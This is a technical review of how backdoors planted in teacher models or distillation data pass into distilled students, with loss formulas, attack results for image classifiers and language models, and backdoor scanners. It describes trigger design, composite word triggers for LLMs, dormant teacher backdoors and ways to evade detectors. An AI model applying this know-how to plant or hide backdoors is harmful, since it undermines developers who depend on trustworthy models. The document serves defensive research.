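# Defending distilled models against inherited backdoors

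## How distillation works and how a backdoor passes through it

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers distil because large models are slow and expensive to run, and because a student that imitates a good teacher is usually more accurate than the same small network trained on labels alone. Developers often download the teacher from a public platform such as Hugging Face. The student may acquire a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the teacher or introduced through manipulated examples in the distillation data.

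### The distillation loss

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, first divide each logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax function. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. Suppose a teacher receives a photograph of a cat and produces the logits 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for lorry:

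| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

At temperature 1, the teacher's output adds almost nothing to the label "cat", but at temperature 4 it gives the student a usable signal that this cat looks more like a dog than a lorry. Hinton and colleagues argue that, for easy tasks, much of what a teacher has learned is contained in the ratios between the probabilities it assigns to wrong answers.

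The student then minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big) + \alpha\, T^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the correct label $y$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the right class at temperature 1. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, between the teacher's softened output $p^{(T)}$ and the student's softened output $q^{(T)}$, which is zero when the two agree. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the softened term shrinking as $1/T^2$.

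A student with logits 4, 0 and 2 for the same photograph gives "cat" a probability of 0.87, so its cross-entropy is low, at 0.14. But the student ranks lorry above dog. Its softened divergence from the teacher is 0.076, or 1.2 when multiplied by 16. With $\alpha = 1$, nearly all of the student's loss comes from the teacher term, even though both models predict "cat".

In one of their 2015 experiments, Hinton and colleagues distilled a recogniser of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the student's training data. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly once they had raised the bias for that class by an amount fitted on the test set. Knowledge about inputs that a student never sees can therefore reach it through the teacher's outputs on other inputs. This is useful for compression, but it is a risk if the teacher can't be trusted.

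*Integrating Knowledge Distillation Methods* (2026) distinguishes three types of distillation. In response-based distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's final outputs. In feature-based distillation, it also learns to match the teacher's features, which are the activations of its intermediate layers. The developer maps teacher and student features to a common size and adds the distance between them to the loss. In relation-based distillation, the student preserves the geometry among features rather than matching individual features. In the version that *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025) describes, the student reproduces the teacher's distances between pairs of data points and angles among triplets of points.

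A language model produces a probability distribution for every token. Developers can also use a cheaper variant of response-based distillation, fine-tuning the student on text that the teacher wrote. The access to the teacher that a method requires matters a good deal for security. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods into those that need text alone (black-box), token logits (grey-box) or internal features (white-box).

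### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model. The trigger is the input pattern that activates it, such as a white square in the corner of an image or a rare string in a prompt. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. An inherited backdoor is one that a student model acquires through distillation.

Researchers report three numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's target behaviour. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows the same behaviour. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs.

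Most papers feature attack success rate (ASR) as their main result, but it can be badly misleading. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in teachers from three families of open language models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. A rare two-letter string triggered a fixed refusal. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student and tested all the models with the trigger, with six other two-letter strings that should have no effect, and with no added string. The table shows some of their results as refusals per 1,000 responses, averaged over three training runs.

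| Model and position of the trigger in training | With the trigger | With another string | With no string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen teacher, end of prompt | 995 | 990 | 3 |
| Qwen student of that teacher | 950 | 437 | 45 |
| Llama student, end of prompt | 969 | 58 | 1 |
| Qwen student, random position | 161 | 186 | 120 |

The top three models have nearly the same ASR (first column), but the Qwen teacher refuses almost any prompt that ends in two stray letters, while the Llama student's backdoor responds to little besides its own trigger. An FTR measured only on plain prompts would not reveal this difference, since it is 0.3% for one and 0.1% for the other, so the tester has to include inputs that resemble triggered ones. The student in the bottom row has an ASR of 16%, but it refuses slightly more often on the wrong strings than on the right one, so it did not inherit even a weak backdoor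 specific to the trigger.

Clean accuracy does not help detect a backdoor either. The Gemma students scored the same whether or not their training data contained triggered prompts. Clean accuracy is useful for measuring how much a defence reduces a model's performance on ordinary inputs.

### Why clean data usually remove a backdoor

The distillation loss is an average over the inputs in the distillation set. If none of them contains the trigger, the teacher's response to the trigger does not affect the loss. A well-made backdoored teacher behaves much like a clean one on inputs without the trigger, so the student receives much the same targets from either.

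Experiments support this for ordinary backdoors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, planted four well-known image backdoors in classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ASR was between 96% and 100% in the teachers and below 1% in every student distilled on clean images. De Muri and colleagues found the same with six published language-model backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Teacher ASR ranged from 10% to 93%, and no student exceeded 6%. For half of the attacks, the student's ASR was no higher than its FTR. Attackers pick rare tokens as triggers to avoid setting the backdoor off by accident, so the triggers appeared in at most about 1% of the instructions in the distillation set, too rarely for the student to learn the backdoor.

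Lee and colleagues call the cause a support mismatch, meaning that the trigger lies outside the range of inputs that the distillation data cover. They also tested the idea from the attacker's side, with a backdoor that responds to patterns already common in clean photographs, and this time the students kept an ASR of 95% to 99%. ASR dropped to zero when the distillation data came from a 50-class subset of ImageNet without the attacker's target class, but stayed above 94% when the subset included that class. This is fairly strong evidence that coverage determines whether a backdoor passes to the student, at least in image classifiers. "Clean" is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a developer can check that nobody has tampered with the images, but can't so easily check that they contain nothing the teacher has learned to treat as a trigger.

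### Routes into the student

A backdoor passes to the student most directly when the distillation set contains the trigger, because the teacher responds to the trigger and the student imitates that response. In the main experiment of Sumit and colleagues, 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts contained the trigger, as could happen when a developer collects part of a corpus from sources that an attacker can influence. When no prompts contained the trigger, no student in any family learned to distinguish it from other strings.

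They also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. With the trigger at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students still refused on 87% to 93% of triggered inputs, so the poisoned examples were enough and the teacher added little. Qwen's student, the smallest of the three, refused on only about 10% of triggered inputs without a teacher, on 62% after training on the teacher's text, and on 95% when it also matched the teacher's logits. The first two Qwen runs used identical triggered examples and differed only in the clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suspect that a related model's prose is easier to fit than human prose and leaves the student more capacity for the few poisoned examples, but they have not tested this.

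A student can acquire a backdoor even when its teacher is clean. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only add images to the distillation set. These images contain the trigger, and the clean teacher already misclassifies them as the attacker's target class, so its predictions match their incorrect labels. The paper reports that the attack remains effective at a 10% poisoning rate. A filter that keeps only images whose labels match the teacher's predictions may well let these through.

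A backdoor can also pass through synthetic data. Sometimes privacy law or the supplier keeps the original training set closed, and a developer with no suitable data turns to data-free distillation, which uses generated or unrelated images instead. A common method searches for inputs on which teacher and student disagree most. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) points out that this search can drift towards the backdoor trigger, even though nobody supplied it. The student starts without the backdoor, so a triggered input switches the teacher to the target class but not the student, which creates a large disagreement.

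They tried ten triggers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With 10,000 clean images from the original distribution, student ASR stayed between 0 and 18%. With each of three data-free methods, between three and eight of the ten triggers transferred to the student with an ASR above 90%. One of these methods uses patches cut from a single large picture and involves no search, so disagreement cannot fully explain the transfer. Hong and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images produce uncertain predictions from the teacher and happen to activate the same neurons as the trigger. To check this, they trained a simple classifier to recognise poisoned inputs from the teacher's logits. It flagged the patches three to four times as often for a trigger that transferred as for one that did not. The explanation remains tentative because this check compared only two triggers and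 the pattern was unclear for generated images.

A backdoor is hardest to spot when it passes through the teacher's behaviour on real, ordinary inputs. How much of the backdoor passes depends on how much of the teacher's output the student receives. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) planted a refusal backdoor in Qwen and Gemma teachers, then distilled them on a public set of instructions without showing the students any backdoor examples. Students that trained on the teacher's text refused 1.1% of triggered prompts on average, about the same rate as untouched models. Students that matched its logits refused 57.5% on average, and 85.5% in the worst case.

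Those figures are for the trigger that transferred best of the four. It consisted of words that are each common in the distillation prompts. According to De Muri and colleagues, who devised this kind of trigger, it transfers because each word on its own shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the target behaviour. The shift is too small to change what the teacher writes, but a student that matches the probabilities still learns it. A developer who read the teacher's answers would probably find nothing wrong with them.

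### What the attacker and the defender control

In most of this literature the attacker is the supplier of the teacher, who controls its architecture, training data and training process, publishes the weights, and has no control over what happens after that. *BackWeak*, a 2025 attack paper, assumes that the attacker knows neither the student's architecture nor the distillation method, and has access only to data from a similar distribution to the victim's dataset, not to the dataset itself. De Muri and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an attacker can guess which datasets developers will use, because they tend to choose the same few public ones. That seems a fair assumption for language models. Ma and colleagues describe a different kind of attacker, who can influence the data but not the teacher.

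The defender is the developer who distils the model. They cannot see how the supplier trained the teacher, but they choose the student, the loss and usually the data. Their access to the teacher varies. If they can download the weights, they can examine the teacher's features and modify it before using it. If the teacher is available only through an API, they may see only its text output. They then cannot inspect its internals, but the results of Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this also narrows the channel through which a backdoor can pass. Many defences also need clean examples. A developer who distils without data has none, so Hong and colleagues assume that the defender has only the teacher.

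Defenders can act before, during or after distillation, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the drawbacks of each option in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*. Cleaning the teacher beforehand requires separate tools to detect and remove the backdoor, and the cleaned teacher may no longer produce a good student. Suppressing the backdoor during distillation avoids those extra steps but requires a method that can train the student and suppress the backdoor at the same time. The researchers prefer this option, which is the one their own proposed method uses. Repairing the student afterwards again requires separate tools.

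Each point at which a developer can act covers different routes for a backdoor, so cost is not the only consideration. Vetting the teacher won't catch poisoned examples in the corpus, and vetting the corpus for known triggers won't catch a signal in the logits. A teacher that passes inspection may still be unsafe. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built teachers that classify triggered inputs correctly, leaving a backdoor detector little to find, but produce backdoored students when distilled on clean data. They advise testing the student every time, whatever the teacher's results.

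A developer can test the finished student without knowing how a backdoor got into it. But the researchers quoted here could compute an ASR because they had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger. A developer with a suspect student has to look for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it.

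## Which backdoors survive distillation

Distillation on clean data removes most backdoors because the student never learns how the teacher responds to the trigger. An attacker who expects distillation therefore has to put the backdoor where distillation will copy it: in the teacher's outputs, its features, its response to patterns that ordinary data already contain, or the distillation data. The location largely determines which defences can work against the backdoor.

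### Triggers fitted to a stand-in student

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021), by Yunjie Ge and colleagues, was an early attempt to give an image classifier a backdoor that would survive response-based distillation. The attacker uses shadow students, which stand in for the model the victim will train, to find a trigger that still works after distillation. Student ASR averaged 95.92% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on GTSRB (German traffic signs).

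The attack is hard to carry out because, according to De Muri and colleagues, the attacker must know the exact dataset on which the student will train. Later attacks require less, and *BackWeak* needs no shadow students. It also examines to what extent the older triggers are adversarial patterns, which can mislead even a model that has no backdoor. If they are, the student did not inherit all of its attack success rate from the teacher. A tester can check this by trying the same trigger on a student distilled from a clean teacher.

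In the 2021 attack, the teacher itself misclassifies triggered images, so a tool that searches teachers for triggers could detect the backdoor. The same tool would have much less to detect in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, where Chen and colleagues keep the teacher's backdoor dormant until distillation.

### Triggers tied to the teacher's features

Feature-based distillation copies much more of the teacher than its answers, and two attacks exploit this. Yao and colleagues designed the latent backdoor attack for transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a trained network to a new task. The attacker trains the teacher to link the trigger to the activations of a middle layer. *CheatKD* (CKD in later work) targets feature-based distillation directly. Its trigger pushes chosen neurons towards a fixed value in one of the layers that the student imitates. The attack's ASR averaged above 85% across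 four datasets and six combinations of models, and according to the abstract, it also works with several distillation methods.

Both attacks assume a malicious supplier with full control of the teacher's training. In the paper that introduces their defence RobustKD, Chen and colleagues compared them with the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, which also works in feature space but poisons the teacher's training set with images whose features resemble those of the target class. The table gives the students' ASR, in per cent, after feature-based distillation, averaged over four teacher–student pairs for CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and GTSRB, and over two pairs for Flower-17 (17 species of flower) and ImageNet.

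| Dataset | CheatKD | Latent backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 95.3 | 75.2 | 22.1 |
| GTSRB | 94.5 | 75.1 | 21.2 |
| Flower-17 | 79.3 | 75.8 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet | 55.1 | 50.0 | 6.8 |

The hidden trigger attack mostly fails to transfer to the student, while the other two attacks succeed about half the time even on ImageNet. The developer would not have noticed a problem from clean accuracy, since every student scored within about five points of its teacher.

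Small differences in this table mean little, because the paper gives different figures elsewhere for the first CIFAR-100 pair. Its ASR under CheatKD is 96% in the table but 90% elsewhere, and its ASR under the latent backdoor attack is 75% in the table but 80% elsewhere. The gap between the hidden trigger and the other two attacks is much too large for such variation to explain. But the comparison does not give the ASR of the hidden-trigger teachers, so some of those backdoors may have been weak before distillation.

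Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to the student's imitation of the teacher's features. This can't be the whole explanation, because all three attacks manipulate features. The two successful attacks probably transfer because they shape the teacher's intermediate layers during training, which the student copies. The hidden-trigger attacker, by contrast, controls only some training images. Nobody has isolated this factor in an experiment, so it remains a guess.

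To see whether such a teacher could reach a victim, Chen and colleagues uploaded a classifier with a latent backdoor to Hugging Face, downloaded it from a second account and distilled it. The student inherited the backdoor. This was a single case, so it doesn't show how often poisoned models get through the platform.

Feature-based distillation requires access to the teacher's activations, so a developer who uses it can at least inspect the signals that carry the backdoor.

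### Triggers that clean images already contain

A trigger can be a feature that already occurs in the distillation data, without an attacker adding it. *INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of an image's brightness, which is roughly its contrast, as the trigger. Any large collection of photographs includes some with unusually high variance. A backdoored teacher assigns these to the target class, and the student learns the same rule from them.

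The attacker in *INK* needs much less control than a malicious supplier. They only poison a small part of the data that someone else uses to train the teacher. They don't know the teacher's architecture and have no access to its training or to the distillation. One version of the attack changes the labels of about 1% of the images. Another alters a few hundred images and leaves all the labels unchanged. An honest supplier could therefore publish a backdoored teacher without knowing it.

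Liu and colleagues distilled their teachers into students in four settings: the same architecture and data, a different architecture, a different dataset, and a slightly different task. On CIFAR-10, student ASR stayed between 94% and 99.8%. On GTSRB, where they did not test a different dataset, it ranged from 85% to 100%. Four other image backdoors worked on 79% to 99% of triggered images in the teacher, but on 3.5% or less in every student.

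The abstract's figure of over 98% after distillation is too high, since seven of the 14 results for the two versions fall below it. The lowest, 85%, comes from a student with the same architecture and data as its teacher, where one would expect transfer to be easiest. Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the trigger will carry over to other datasets, but their experiments are better evidence. The argument models an image's pixels as random draws from a bell curve, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related.

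A naturally occurring trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because some ordinary images will set off the backdoor, so its FTR is above zero by design. Liu and colleagues do not report the FTR, but in the version that changes labels, about 1% of the training images exceed the threshold. A developer with trustworthy labels could look for such a backdoor by checking whether the teacher's mistakes cluster among images with similar overall properties, such as high contrast. If the FTR is low, there would be few such mistakes, and the developer would have to think of the right property to check.

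### Triggers made of common words

Attackers have a similar opportunity with language models, because some words appear in almost any set of instructions. De Muri and colleagues found that rare triggers do not transfer, then built composite triggers from several words that are each common in distillation prompts but seldom occur together.

The attacker in this case trains the teacher and tries to guess which dataset the developer will use. The developer chooses clean prompts, samples answers from the teacher and trains the student to match the teacher's logits. In the main experiments, the teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the student was one with 3 billion. De Muri and colleagues planted two behaviours, answering harmful requests and replying in French, in separate teachers.

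The next table shows the students' results after distillation on four public datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), ShareGPT (conversations with real users), CodeAlpaca (programming) and OpenMathInstruct2 (mathematics). Each pair is FTR / ASR in per cent. The attacker picked the trigger words either from Alpaca alone or from the first three datasets, never from the mathematics set. The second column shows how often students of a clean teacher answered harmful requests.

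| Distillation data | Harmful answers, clean teacher | Harmful answers, words from Alpaca | Harmful answers, words from three datasets | French, words from Alpaca | French, words from three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 10.0 | 1.9 / 23.9 | 2.6 / 16.9 | 1.9 / 62.8 | 2.1 / 31.1 |
| ShareGPT | 9.0 | 2.2 / 7.8 | 6.4 / 59.9 | 3.5 / 13.4 | 3.3 / 67.9 |
| CodeAlpaca | 9.0 | 2.3 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 36.9 | 1.9 / 50.2 | 3.1 / 64.0 |
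| OpenMathInstruct2 | 20.0 | 15.8 / 24.0 | 19.2 / 31.3 | 0.2 / 10.6 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

The teachers had attack success rates between 92% and 99%, so much of the backdoor is lost during distillation, but what remains can still be serious. A student trained on ShareGPT answered 60% of harmful requests with the trigger and 6% without it.

The results for datasets that the attacker did not anticipate are weaker than De Muri and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the harmful backdoor transfers in almost all cases. Trigger words from Alpaca raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 8% in the ShareGPT student, but a student of a clean teacher gave harmful answers to 9% of requests without any trigger. The attacker had trained the teacher to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent, which made its students safer than usual. The trigger roughly cancelled that effect, so an attacker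 would gain nothing from the response to it that the student inherited.

The French experiment is easier to interpret because students of a clean teacher never replied in French. When the trigger words came from Alpaca, students answered half of the triggered prompts in French, even after distillation on programming tasks. Choosing words from more datasets spread the attack more widely but halved its ASR on Alpaca. With either choice of words, the backdoor transferred poorly through the mathematics data.

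De Muri and colleagues tested the explanation by removing every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word, then returning the examples in stages. The more they returned, the more of the backdoor the student acquired. Most of the effect came from examples with just one of the words, which are far more numerous than those with two or three. This is good evidence that the backdoor transfers through single trigger words. The complete trigger rarely occurs in the distillation data, so a search for it would find almost nothing.

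The figures vary with the choice of models. With Qwen models, the student answered 63% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it, although the teacher's FTR was only 4%. A Mistral student of a Llama teacher answered 21% in both cases. The Mistral student has become less safe with or without the trigger and shows no sign of a backdoor, although De Muri and colleagues count these results as evidence that the attack generalises. For French, the gap between ASR and FTR was at least 48 points in all three combinations of models, so the attack does extend beyond one model family.

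The developer's training settings also affect how much of the backdoor the student inherits. When De Muri and colleagues trained the student with LoRA, a method that updates a small set of added weights, ASR for harmful answers rose from 23% at the lowest learning rate to 48% at the highest. The student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. A developer could therefore roughly double the backdoor's ASR while tuning the learning rate for another purpose, and a single published ASR is a poor guide to the results of other training runs.

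In an earlier paper on attacking language models, *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Cheng, Wu and colleagues also start from the problem that traditional text backdoors fail to transfer, and search for triggers that transfer better. They say the attacker has limited knowledge of the distillation process. De Muri and colleagues describe the attack as one on text classification that requires knowledge of the distillation data, which would make it less of a threat to a developer who keeps the data private.

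The composite trigger reaches the student through the teacher's token probabilities, so training only on the teacher's text largely blocks it, as Mansurov and colleagues found. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies token probabilities for it, so the trigger could in principle still reach the student.

### A clean teacher and poisoned images

In the attack by Ma and colleagues, a clean teacher already misclassifies the attacker's triggered images as the target class, so inspecting the teacher does not help. To choose these images, the attacker needs a way to check the teacher's predictions. The images could then enter the distillation set through an open repository or a web page the developer scrapes.

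The teacher's mistake is essential to the attack, as Ma and colleagues showed by varying how much the labels and the teacher's outputs each count in the student's loss. In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker might add the trigger to an image of a deer and label it "frog". The clean teacher still classifies the image as a deer, so its output conflicts with the label. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of ordinary poisoning fell from nearly 100% when only the labels counted to nearly zero when only the teacher's outputs did. With images that fool the teacher, the labels and outputs agree on "frog", and ASR stayed above roughly 80% at every weighting. Relying on a trusted teacher's outputs therefore protects against wrong labels, but not against images that the teacher misclassifies.

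The attack requires fewer poisoned images than its stated rate of 10% suggests, because Ma and colleagues count the rate as a share of the one class that the attacker wants the student to misclassify. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 10% is about 500 images, or 1% of the whole set. At that level, student ASR was about 75%, and it rose above 95% when they poisoned the entire class. ASR remained at 99% or more as they reduced the student from 11 million to 3 million parameters.

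The attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker alters the images. Of the 11 methods that Ma and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, six gave an ASR above 90% when labels and teacher had equal weight, while the weakest gave 13%. For comparison, a student distilled on clean images mistook about 4% of triggered deer for frogs. Ma and colleagues suggest that some methods fail because the student learns to recognise the alteration instead of the trigger, and the test images were ordinary ones with only the trigger added.

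They also attacked students on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where ASR was between 90% and 98%. But students of the same architectures trained on clean data already mistook between 7% and 39% of triggered chihuahuas for Egyptian cats, the target class. One student trained on the teacher's outputs alone had a clean accuracy of 51%, compared with 77% without the poisoned data, a drop that a developer would probably notice. Each experiment used a single pair of classes, so it is unclear how well the attack works when the two classes look less alike.

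Ma and colleagues propose, but did not test, three checks on the distillation data. A developer could reject images whose predicted class changes under small transformations, look for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class, or screen for a repeated trigger. The second seems the most promising because it looks for the mismatch between appearance and prediction that the attack depends on, but it would also discard some clean images that are hard for the teacher to classify.

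### Where a defence could reach each attack

A developer can in principle test the finished student for any of these backdoors, so the last column lists earlier opportunities to defend against them. Each opportunity is inferred from where the signal lies, and its inclusion does not mean that a defence has worked there.

| Attack | Location of the signal | What the attacker must control | Stage at which a defence could reach it |
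|---|---|---|---|
| *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* | The teacher's outputs | The teacher's training; the attacker must also know the student's dataset | Before distillation, by searching the teacher for triggers |
| Latent backdoor attack | Activations of a middle layer | The teacher's training | Before or during distillation, with access to the teacher's features |
| *CheatKD* | Fixed activations of chosen neurons | The teacher's training | Before or during distillation, with access to the teacher's features |
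| *INK* (Liu and colleagues) | The teacher's predictions for unusual but clean images | A small part of the teacher's training data | Before distillation, by comparing the teacher's predictions with trusted labels |
| Composite trigger (De Muri and colleagues) | Token probabilities on ordinary prompts | The teacher's training; the attacker must also guess the kind of distillation data | During distillation, by filtering or withholding the probabilities |
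| Clean teacher, poisoned images (Ma and colleagues) | The distillation images and the teacher's mistakes on them | Part of the distillation data; the attacker must also be able to check the teacher's predictions | Before distillation, by screening the images |

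## Inspecting the teacher before distillation

A developer who has downloaded a teacher's weights can scan the model for a backdoor before distilling it. Most scanners look for signs that a trigger changes the teacher's own predictions, so they can miss a backdoor that takes effect only in the student.

### Searching for an unusually small trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) scans a model for backdoors by looking at how much of each image must change before the model mistakes every image for the same wrong class. Normally a large part of each image must change, but in a backdoored model a small patch is enough.

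The scanner needs the model's weights and some clean images. It treats each class in turn as the attacker's possible target $t$ and searches for a trigger that would send all other images there. The trigger consists of a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

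The search minimises the following sum over the clean images, where $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The cross-entropy falls as the model assigns more of the altered images to class $t$. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, so it penalises large triggers. During the search, the scanner adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images.

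The scanner now has one trigger size $s_i$ per class and looks for a class whose trigger is much smaller than the rest. It measures the spread of the sizes by their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A few extreme values barely affect it. The anomaly index of class $i$ is

$$\frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

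The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Here is an example with invented sizes for a model with ten classes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | 22 | 71 | 64 | 80 | 58 | 75 | 67 | 90 | 61 | 73 |
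| Distance from the median | 47 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Anomaly index | 4.53 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 2.02 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

The median size is 69 and the median distance from it is 7, so the denominator is 10.4. The scanner flags class 0. Class 7 also has an index above 2, but the scanner ignores it because its trigger is unusually large.

The threshold is fairly lenient. The scanner would still flag class 0 if its trigger had a size of 48, only 30% below the median. Wang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but this applies to a single class. If the sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, the scanner would flag about 2.3% of clean classes, and about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class.

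Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models whose triggers covered between 1% and 7% of the image and had an attack success rate of at least 97%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The scan took 5.2 hours for a model that recognises 1,283 faces, and a full scan of their largest models would have taken up to 17 days. They shortened the scan by stopping the search for each class early and completing it only for the most suspicious classes.

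### Amplifying the pixels

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, examine images instead of models. Their method multiplies all pixel values in an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and caps them at the maximum, so the image becomes brighter until much of it is white. The model's prediction for a clean image usually changes along the way. For a triggered image it tends to stay on the attacker's target class. The score is the share of the five brightened versions that keep the original prediction $C(x)$:

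$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{n \in \{3,5,7,9,11\}} \mathbf{1}\big[C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\big]$$

An image's score is the fraction of its versions that keep the original prediction, so an image that keeps it in four of five versions scores 0.8. The tester treats images that score above a chosen threshold as containing a trigger. The method needs only the predicted class, so it also works through an API. A tester with some clean images of each class can correct for classes whose images tend to keep their prediction even without a trigger.

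Guo and colleagues report the probability that a triggered image scores higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This probability averaged 0.93 across six attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. It dropped to 0.47 against an attacker who trained the model to classify brightened triggered images correctly, although a little random noise then disabled most of that backdoor.

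A more basic limitation is that the method needs triggered images, and a developer inspecting a teacher without knowing the trigger has none. The method is therefore more useful for filtering the inputs of a deployed model than for scanning a teacher before distillation.

### Reading only the final layer

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, a scanner that uses no images and reads only the weights and biases of the model's final layer. This layer computes the logit of class $i$ from the features $f(x)$ as $w_i^\top f(x) + b_i$. An attacker's training on triggered images raises the target class's logit for those images and often leaves that class with unusual weights or an unusual bias.

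The anomaly varies with the attack and the architecture, so the scanner combines up to 62 indicators, such as the average and the length of each class's weight vector. It averages them into one score per class and compares the resulting profile with that of clean models. If the profiles differ too much, it flags the model and identifies the highest-scoring class as the target.

Yu and colleagues compared several scanners on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. The table gives the percentage of each group that Neural Cleanse and the best version of DFBScanner flagged.

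| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, backdoored | Neural Cleanse, clean | DFBScanner, backdoored | DFBScanner, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 53 | 18 | 88 | 2 |
| GTSRB | 54 | 13 | 99 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 70 | 16 | 98 | 2 |

Neural Cleanse does much worse here than in its original tests, mainly because many of the newer triggers are not patches. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 45% for Neural Cleanse, but the rate calculated from the results for the four datasets is 58%.

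DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoored models overall, with false alarms on 0.95% of the clean ones, and took about a millisecond per model. These figures come from the smaller comparison, although they appear in the abstract beside a benchmark of over 5,000 backdoored models. On 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was similar, at 97.22%, but the false alarm rate was higher, at 4.19%.

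A developer with a single teacher would struggle to reproduce these results. Yu and colleagues first tuned the scanner on 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, with separate settings for each combination of dataset and architecture. They also tried it without these reference models, comparing the models in a batch with one another and flagging the outliers. In the largest of these batch trials, the scanner found 51 of 54 backdoored models with no false alarms. A platform that hosts many similar models could use this second method.

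An attacker can also leave the final layer unchanged. When Yu and colleagues trained backdoored models around a frozen final layer from a clean model, DFBScanner detected only 12% of them on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. Freezing the layer lowered the attack success rate by eight or nine percentage points. Yu and colleagues did not test any backdoor that stays dormant until distillation.

### A backdoor that is dormant in the teacher

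In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen and colleagues designed SCAR, an attack whose backdoor takes effect only in students distilled from the teacher. To achieve this, the attacker simulates distillation while training the teacher, without knowing which scanner or distillation method others will use. The trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image.

The table gives the ASR, in per cent, of ResNet-50 teachers and of three types of student after distillation on clean data. The ImageNet subset has 50 classes.

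| Dataset | Distillation | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Response-based | 1.50 | 99.94 | 99.02 | 86.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature-based | 1.50 | 99.90 | 98.22 | 77.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relation-based | 1.50 | 99.93 | 98.44 | 90.09 |
| ImageNet subset | Response-based | 2.12 | 81.69 | 72.86 | 53.55 |
| ImageNet subset | Feature-based | 2.12 | 74.29 | 57.63 | 52.98 |
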